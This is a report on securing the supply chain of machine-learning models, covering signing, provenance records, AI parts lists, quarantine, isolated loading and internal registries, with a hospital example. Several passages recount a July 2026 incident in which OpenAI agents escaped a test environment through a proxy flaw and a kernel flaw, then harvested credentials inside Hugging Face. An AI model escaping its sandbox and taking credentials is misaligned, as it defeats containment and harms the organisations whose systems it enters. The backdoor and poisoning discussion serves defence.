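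Hashing takes most of the time needed to sign a model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, using a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing Llama-3.1-8B, a 30-gigabyte repository, took 1.5 seconds. The 2.3-terabyte repository of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, partly because it was much larger than the server's memory. Signing itself added about half a second, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing.

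### How Sigstore avoids long-kept keys

Older signing methods require a publisher to keep a private key secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in the publisher's name. Managing these keys is also a nuisance. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, a long-established signing program, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of its models. Python's public package index stopped supporting similar signatures in 2023 because few people used them and many could not be verified.

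Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-kept key with a login. IBM used it for the older Granite models.

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys for a single signature.
2. The publisher logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or the publisher's own company. The provider issues a token that confirms who has logged in.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
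4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to the public log. It no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later. A thief who breaks into the publisher's computer the following month will find no signing key. The absence of a stored key matters more now that criminals are using ARTEX agents to steal software-signing certificates.

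The log is modelled on Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. Entries can be added but not removed. If somebody signs a model as IBM without permission, IBM can find the entry and warn its users. But IBM has to monitor the log, and the warning may come too late for people who have already loaded the model.

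For Granite 5.0 and later, IBM has switched from Sigstore to a conventional certificate from DigiCert. The checking program confirms that the certificate leads back to DigiCert, which also issues certificates to many other organisations. Users therefore have to compare the certificate fingerprints the program displays with those on IBM's website.

### What a signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone in control of a particular identity signed exactly these files. As Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no information about what the model does or how the publisher made it.

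The table compares a signature with pinning a model to one commit.

| Situation | Checking for the expected publisher's signature | Pinning to an approved commit |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger imitates a well-known publisher | Stops the attack if the user knows the publisher's real identity | Does not help a user who pins the imitation |
| A stranger registers a deleted account name | Stops the attack, unless the signature's identity is the account name itself | Stops the attack |
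| An intruder changes a file after approval | Stops the attack, unless the intruder can sign as the publisher | Stops the attack |
| The publisher changes a file after approval | Does not help, because the publisher can sign the new version | Stops the change |
| An honest publisher releases a poisoned model | Does not help | Does not help |

The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter shows why users have to know which identity to expect. The attacker could have signed that repository with their own account, and a website that labelled it only "signed" would have been correct. The attacker also wrote the instructions on the page, so they could have told users to check for the wrong identity. Users need to get the correct identity from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as OpenAI's own website.

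Whether signatures protect against someone re-registering an old account name depends on who confirms the signer's identity. A stranger who takes over IBM's old name on a hub still can't log in through IBM's identity provider to sign as IBM. But if the hub confirms identities by account name, the new owner could produce valid signatures under the old name. A hub can avoid this by never reusing names or by including a permanent account number in the signature.

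If a hub signs models automatically as people upload them, an attacker with a stolen upload token can probably sign as the victim too. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, so this is a realistic risk. A break-in at the hub could be worse. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 found a key for making valid identity tokens. If a hub confirms publishers' identities, someone who stole a similar key from it might be able to sign as any of them.

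Pinning covers large files, such as the weights, only indirectly, because the repository usually stores a pointer containing each file's hash instead of the file. Unless the user's software checks the downloaded files against these hashes, the user still relies on the hub to send the right ones.

A commit identifier also does not verify who published the model, since anyone can create a repository and share its identifier. The two methods therefore work best together. A company can check the signature when it first approves a model, then pin that version, and repeat both steps before an upgrade.

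Neither method would detect a backdoor that the publisher doesn't know about. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it before every use, but assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems. If the training data was poisoned, the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher signs them. The signature can still help once the backdoor is found, because it identifies exactly which files the publisher has to withdraw.

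### Records of how a model was trained

A provenance record describes how a publisher made a model. Google (2023) proposed adapting such records from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that sets requirements for recording how developers build ordinary software.

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training a model to building a program, with the training code as the source code and the training data as components from elsewhere. Under that comparison, SLSA's three build levels would apply to a model roughly as follows.

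| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the developers built the program | A record of the training code, data and settings |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | The training service signs the record, so the research team can't simply write its own |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from them | Other training jobs can't interfere, and the training code can't forge the record |

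ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model. A level 3 record might have shown that the training job used different code or data from what the company had approved. It would not have shown whether the approved code and data were safe.

A record of origin can identify a dataset by its hash but can't show that the examples in it are harmless. The record is more useful after somebody discovers poisoned data, because it shows which models used that dataset.

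Many publishers don't want to disclose their training data, so Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to answer questions about individual items without revealing the rest. The publisher hashes every item, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and releases this final hash with the model. To prove later that an item was in the set, the publisher supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that item to the final hash. For 100 million items, this path has about 27 steps if the structure is balanced.

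The full method adds cryptography to hide the other items and can also prove that an item was not in the set. In a test with 100 million items, preparing the structure took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

However, a dishonest publisher could train on an item and leave it out of the structure. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could check the data, or that special hardware could confirm which data the training program used. Mathematical proofs of the whole training process also exist, but are still too slow or too large for big models.

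### Parts lists for AI systems

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product, so that its owner can quickly check whether it contains a part with a newly discovered flaw. Two widely used formats now cover AI. SPDX has an AI profile for describing models and a separate profile for datasets. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models that can record much of what a model card contains.

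The simplified example below shows the kind of information either format can hold about `toothfAIry`, the invented dental model from the discussion of abandoned account names.

| Field | Example entry | How a hospital could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | `toothfAIry` 2.1 | Compare it with the downloaded repository |
| Supplier | DentalAI | Check the signature |
| Hash of the weights | A SHA-256 fingerprint | Recalculate it |
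| Original model | An open image-recognition model, with its commit | Ask for a signed training record |
| Training data | 40,000 labelled dental images, with a hash | Ask for a signed training record |
| Limitations | Not tested on children | Test the model |

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif criticises both formats for describing a model's history without cryptographic proof. A supplier can sign the whole list, but the signature only shows who made the claims.

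Unverified claims about a model's origin can still help trace models derived from a flagged one. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used the "base model" labels on Hugging Face to look for models derived from 16,977 that a security database had flagged. They found 419 fine-tuned versions. One flagged text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, was the base for 24 other models, some of which used the same unsafe file format. Uploaders can omit the label, so the real number of derived models could be higher.

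### The case for signing, and the objections

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that open models already face many of the threats that affect ordinary software, including tampering and impersonation. Model cards can't establish a model's origin because users have to take the publisher's word for the cards' contents. Many attacks also rely on tricking people, which no technical measure can reliably prevent. They therefore focus on making tampering easier to detect, and recommend that hubs sign models by default during upload.

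The paper considers three objections to signing models: that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools are changing too quickly for a standard, and that signing adds too much overhead. The measured hashing times are short enough to mostly resolve the overhead objection. Because the tools are changing, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest adding signing to hubs instead of to every model library.

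By late 2026, signing was only a partly convincing answer. IBM still called it "experimental" and warned that future changes might break existing procedures. The package index listed Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a later version of the OpenSSF software, as an alpha release.

Derived models are a bigger problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning changes some of a model's weights, while adapters add new weights alongside the old ones. A finished system may combine several models, adapters and templates from different publishers. Each part can have a valid signature even if nobody has signed or tested the combination.

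Many people also run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantization changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature would be just as valid if that person were dishonest.

The alternative is to repeat the conversion from the original weights and see whether the result has the same hash. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to do this reliably. GGUF has no standard field for the software environment used in the conversion, so the files were unlikely to include it, and the model cards did not supply the missing information either. The original weights and any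 calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After they added the exact precision used for each block of weights and matched one compiler setting, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 computer. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem for recent models. Whoever converts a model also has to publish the calibration data, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate it exactly.

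A successful reproduction shows that the converter did not tamper with the file, but not that the model is safe. Someone can design the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression. Anyone who then converted those weights honestly would produce the same harmful file.

### Adoption by late 2026

Large companies have begun to sign their own models. Nvidia uses the OpenSSF format to sign the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM released Granite 4.0 with signatures in October 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*.

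Google's Kaggle has tried signing models without requiring extra work from publishers. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site, and showed users the result. *Case Study* says OpenSSF had "integrated" signing into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is not good evidence that every Kaggle model is signed.

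Hugging Face is the most important gap because of its size. The safeguards that Digregorio and colleagues list for the hub are all scanners, not signature checks. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could apply its experience from NGC there, but it would not control most of the hub's publishers.

| Organisation | Use of signatures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signs the models it hosts in NGC | Customers have to arrange the checks |
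| IBM | Signs Granite models | Still calls the feature experimental |
| Google | Tested automatic signing on Kaggle | Described as a prototype |
| Hugging Face | Supports GPG signatures on commits | Found on fewer than 2% of models in 2023 and 2024 |

There seems to be no published count of models with OpenSSF signatures, and the share for GPG, a different method, is several years old. Even in ordinary software, where developers have had signing tools for much longer, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. Almost all of those signatures were made with GPG or similar programs.

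Few users seem to check the signatures that do exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking models as they are downloaded to a server "remains manual". Red Hat, a business software company, offers a tool that checks the signature before a model starts on a Kubernetes cluster, but administrators must label the programs they want it to cover.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked in public code for checks of a model's origin. They started with 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that used the flagged models, and extracted common coding patterns. None of the patterns included such a check. These projects may be less careful than most, and the method could miss checks that are rare or that a company performs elsewhere. Still, this suggests that signatures will have little effect until the software that loads models checks them automatically.

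## Quarantine, isolated loading and internal registries

Most software that loads models does not check signatures automatically, but an organisation can check outside models itself before its developers load them. Someone examines and tests each model before it enters an internal store, and developers load models only from that store. Government security agencies have recommended most parts of this process since 2024.

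### What the official guidance recommends

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It tells them not to run an outside model "right away" in their normal environment, but to inspect it first in a secure development zone. The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

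The newest guidance covers the whole AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it on 16 October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is New Zealand's edition of the revised text. The March revision added sections on quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

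| | April 2024 | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Running AI systems that others built | Data for training and operating AI | The whole AI supply chain |
| What to do with outside material | Inspect models in a secure development zone | Verify datasets before taking them in, and sign them on arrival | Quarantine and test data on isolated systems; verify, test and approve each model version |
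| How far to trust the supplier | Prefer suppliers that build in security from the start | Consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contain nothing known to be compromised | Prefer reputable suppliers, but treat everything from the web as untrusted |

The certificate in the 2025 document would be hard to get from a stranger on a model hub. It also covers only known problems, so an honest publisher could sign it without knowing about 250 poisoned documents in the training data. The 2026 guidance relies less on the supplier's word, but its quarantine section is about data. The 2024 advice to use a separate zone covers models.

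Other official texts are less specific. According to NSA, earlier guidelines by the UK centre and CISA call for providers of AI components to build in security, which does little to help a company that has to judge a finished model. The 2026 guidance refers readers to a NIST catalogue of attacks on machine learning. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2025) reproduces a report by MITRE, a US research organisation, that recommends controls from NIST's general security catalogue.

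### Request and quarantine

Suppose a hospital wants to use `toothfAIry`, the invented dental model, whose repository contains pickle weights and one Python file. A developer requests it by name and exact commit. A reviewer then looks up DentalAI's account through the company's own website and asks for a parts list that names the training data and known limitations.

A careful reviewer would catch an imitation like the fake Privacy Filter at this point, but not a poisoned model from the real publisher. The main drawback is delay, and people who have to wait too long may download the model some other way. HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 76% called "shadow AI", the use of AI without the organisation's approval, a definite or probable problem. Deciding quickly on commonly requested models may therefore improve security more than adding another check.

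Next, an import machine downloads the approved commit to isolated storage, where nothing opens the files, and records a hash of each one. No other machine in the hospital can contact the hub. A stranger who later registers DentalAI's old name or replaces a file in the repository can't affect the hospital's copy. Anything harmful already in the files stays there, including any trojan like the one in the `Mir2k` models.

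Storage is the obvious expense, because large models can take up terabytes and the hospital would temporarily need space for both the quarantined and the approved copy. Security fixes from the publisher also arrive later, because each new version has to go through quarantine first.

### Scanning and conversion

The reviewer checks the publisher's signature first, if there is one, because later steps change the files. Scanners then look for harmful pickle instructions and, in other formats, for malicious templates or data hidden after the weights. The scanners catch familiar attacks but miss backdoors and many new techniques, and someone has to investigate their false alarms.

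In 2024, NSA recommended using scanners made for AI "if and when available". NCSC-NZ now reports a growing range of tools, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and tells users to assess them before relying on them. ModelScan's results varied enough between the tests described earlier to justify that caution.

A person also has to read the Python file, because model scanners mainly examine saved weights. Reading a short file may take an hour, but a new model architecture can come with thousands of lines.

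The hospital then converts the weights to safetensors, so that nobody has to load the pickle file again. But the conversion program must read the pickle file first, and an ordinary load would run any code in it. The hospital should convert the file on the disposable machine described below, preferably with a restricted loader, and keep only the safetensors file. The conversion doesn't remove a backdoor or make the Python file any safer. It also changes the hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches.

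NCSC-NZ writes that safe formats and loading options "rarely have significant downsides". This is somewhat optimistic. Kellas and colleagues found that about 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories they checked contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. For such a model, the hospital would have to find another loader, load it normally in isolation, or choose a different model.

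### Loading on a disposable machine

Now the hospital loads the model for the first time, on a machine that exists only for this test. The machine has no passwords or access tokens and can't connect to any other system. Staff copy out the results and the converted weights, then delete the machine.

Code like that in the fake Llama model would find no credentials to steal there and have no way to send anything out. Its attempts would probably also expose it, because a dental model has no reason to contact a server or search for passwords. Even a failed attempt would be grounds for rejecting the model.

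The test misses code that does nothing harmful until certain conditions are met. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs of a virtual machine before doing anything harmful, and other code might wait for a certain date. The test also misses a backdoor in the weights, which does nothing unusual during loading.

Complete isolation also breaks some legitimate models, because their libraries download extra code or files while loading. Staff have to find out what is missing and bring it in by the same route as the model. This is tedious, but it reveals dependencies the hospital might not have known about.

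The type of isolation matters too. Containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network connections. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape its container and take over the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware.

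In 2024, the NSA accepted either a hardened container or a virtual machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* is stricter, advising against running any untrusted program on a shared kernel. It concludes that "containers don't contain", since agents in the July 2026 incident escaped from one through a kernel flaw. It also warns that user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives each container its own set of user accounts, may make matters worse.

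A virtual machine usually needs more memory and takes longer to start. Giving it a graphics processor is also more complicated, and NCSC-NZ points out that the drivers and firmware of AI processors create further openings for attack. An ordinary processor is often enough for a loading test, though it is slow with large models.

The test machine has neither credentials nor a network connection, because a virtual machine alone would not have helped much against what the agents did inside Hugging Face. They got the node's credentials because their container could reach the metadata service, and they could have done the same from a virtual machine with that access.

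### Testing the model's behaviour

The hospital next tests `toothfAIry` on dental images that its own dentists have labelled. Images from DentalAI's repository would be a poor choice, because an attacker who altered the model could have altered them too. NCSC-NZ makes the same point about reference data in general and recommends repeating the tests throughout the model's life.

Such tests can show that the model is less accurate than advertised or does badly on one group of patients, but they are unlikely to trigger a backdoor. This may be the most expensive step, because dentists have to spend time labelling enough images.

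NCSC-NZ also suggests running several models on the same task and investigating when one disagrees with the others. This takes a lot of computing power, and NCSC-NZ acknowledges that it may be impractical where the risk is low. It could also fail if the models are derived from the same poisoned model.

The other is to alter the model by removing some weights, compressing it or training it further, to disrupt hidden malware or poisoning. This often makes the model less accurate. It is also unreliable, since backdoors in one experiment described earlier survived three stages of clean training.

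### Approval and the internal registry

If the model passes, the hospital uses its own key to sign the whole folder, including the converted weights, the configuration and the Python file that the reviewer read. It then adds the folder to an internal registry, a store of model versions that staff may use. NCSC-NZ recommends listing specific versions and approving each one only after it passes verification and testing.

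The NSA adds that organisations should keep a hash and an encrypted copy of every release where nobody can tamper with them, and store the encryption keys somewhere else. If an update causes problems, they can quickly go back to the last version that worked.

The registry stops developers from loading an unapproved version. It also exposes tampering inside the network if the loading software checks the hospital's signature every time. It can't correct a reviewer's mistake, and the signature may make a bad model look more trustworthy. Staff have to keep the registry up to date and rescan old models when new attacks become known.

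A mirror that copies whatever developers request offers much less protection than a registry that admits only scanned and approved models, although both give models an internal address. JFrog (2026) writes that an approved list without a malware scan is merely "a list of names". JFrog sells registry software with scanning, but the argument is sound.

An internal registry is also an access control, and it can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy. Rapid7 notes that the proxy was meant to limit the agents' network access.

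### Credentials and outgoing connections

The hospital can now use the model but still shouldn't assume that it is harmless. The table shows one way to limit what each machine can reach.

| Machine | Connections it may open | Credentials on it |
|---|---|---|
| Import machine | The hub, for downloads only, and the quarantine storage | At most a read-only token for the hub |
| Loading machine | None | None |
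| Model server | The registry and the dental application | Short-lived ones for those two tasks |
| Developer's computer | The registry, but not the hub | The developer's own login |

Under these default-deny rules, a firewall blocks every outgoing connection that is not on an approved list. This would stop a delayed attack from fetching more malware or sending patient data to an unfamiliar server, but it can't stop harm that comes through the model's ordinary answers, for example if a backdoor makes it overlook cavities.

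Staff have to maintain the rules by adding an exception whenever a program needs a new destination, and a rule that is too strict can interrupt work. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* proposes a simpler version for organisations that can't manage this. All machines look up internet addresses through the organisation's own server, which blocks lookups for public services that attackers often use, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. This blocklist lets through any service that isn't on it, and it has no effect on connections that don't need a lookup.

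Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. But at the average pace of the agents inside Hugging Face on 11 July, a 15-minute token would still have allowed about 80 actions. A credential's permissions therefore matter at least as much as its lifetime, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends limiting both. Kaspersky also advises against storing many secrets together. Following this advice would have made Hugging Face's collection of 136 credentials less valuable to the agents.

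### How many organisations do this

There seems to be no good measurement. The MITRE report on ComplianceHub.Wiki says most organisations will acquire language models with little or no way of judging the risk of running them, but it gives no figure. Most available figures come from companies that sell security products.

An earlier HiddenLayer survey of 250 IT leaders, summarised by Anvilogic, found that 97% used models from public repositories, but only half of the organisations scanned models before using them. HiddenLayer's 2026 survey found that 93% relied on open repositories. In the same survey, 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, so the surveys are not a reliable guide to the number of attacks.

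JFrog reported in 2025 that more than a third of organisations managed access to approved models by hand. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,508 professionals in eight countries. Of the respondents, 97% claimed to have certified model governance and 53% ran AI models on their own systems, but only 40% used tools to detect malicious packages.

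JFrog doubts the 97% because its researchers found 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. But finding malicious models on a public hub doesn't show that any company's controls have failed. The 40% is a better reason for doubt, although it concerns software packages in general. Another is that 48% of organisations needed at least a week to prove compliance for an audit.

Usage records avoid the problem of people overstating what they do. Customers of JFrog's cloud service stored 43,823 Hugging Face artefacts at the end of 2025, up from 12,750 a year earlier. These customers had 2,387 internal storage areas for such artefacts, compared with 143,244 for JavaScript packages. Their internal model stores were therefore growing quickly but still rare. The records don't show whether anyone had tested the models, and other organisations may use different software.

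None of these figures shows how many organisations load new models on an isolated machine.

### What is left of the perimeter

Several of these steps use perimeter methods, such as a single point of entry and a list of permitted connections. After the July intrusion, security practitioners disagreed about how much these methods still help. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a cloud security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that "behavioral anomaly detection at the infrastructure level", not perimeter defences, had caught the intruder. Morin advises companies to check whether they would notice an ordinary application starting a container with unusually broad permissions.

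In the same article, Jeremy Powell, security chief at Sumo Logic, puts more weight on egress control, careful handling of credentials, and segmentation, which divides a network into parts with few connections between them. He also wants detection that keeps up with the attack, so he and Morin differ mainly in emphasis. Sysdig sells the kind of detection that Morin credits. Powell's preference is a little more persuasive because Sumo Logic sells log analysis rather than the measures he emphasizes.

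The intrusion gives both some support. Monitoring uncovered the attack but didn't stop the agents from reaching several clusters, and a rule about network addresses kept them out of the main production database.

The next intruder may be less conspicuous. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a panel discussion of the breach. Rob T. Lee, the institute's head of research, pointed out that nobody had told the agents to be stealthy, and advised companies to rehearse for a stealthy attacker. Joshua Wright, who teaches there, expects detection based on known patterns to become outdated faster, because published accounts of attacks become training data for later models. Wright has more confidence in isolation and in decoys such as fake credentials.

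Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends looking for actions that an intruder can't easily avoid. These include a data-processing program opening a command line, a search for credentials, unusual use of those credentials, and a new program contacting an unfamiliar address. A model server has few legitimate reasons to do any of these, so false alarms should be rarer there than on a developer's computer. The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests monitoring sequences of actions, since installing a package, looking up a credential and opening a connection can each be normal on its own.

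Limits on connections work even if nobody recognises the intruder, but they fail when an approved service carries the stolen data, as Hugging Face did for the fake Llama model. Detection could still catch an unusual upload there, although a patient attacker might keep it small enough to look normal.

Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance suggested on the SANS panel that companies first strengthen the boundaries around their one to three most important systems, then add decoys. This is still perimeter defence, but around much smaller areas. The hospital would probably start with its patient records. The dental application can send `toothfAIry` the image it needs to analyse without giving the model server access to those records.
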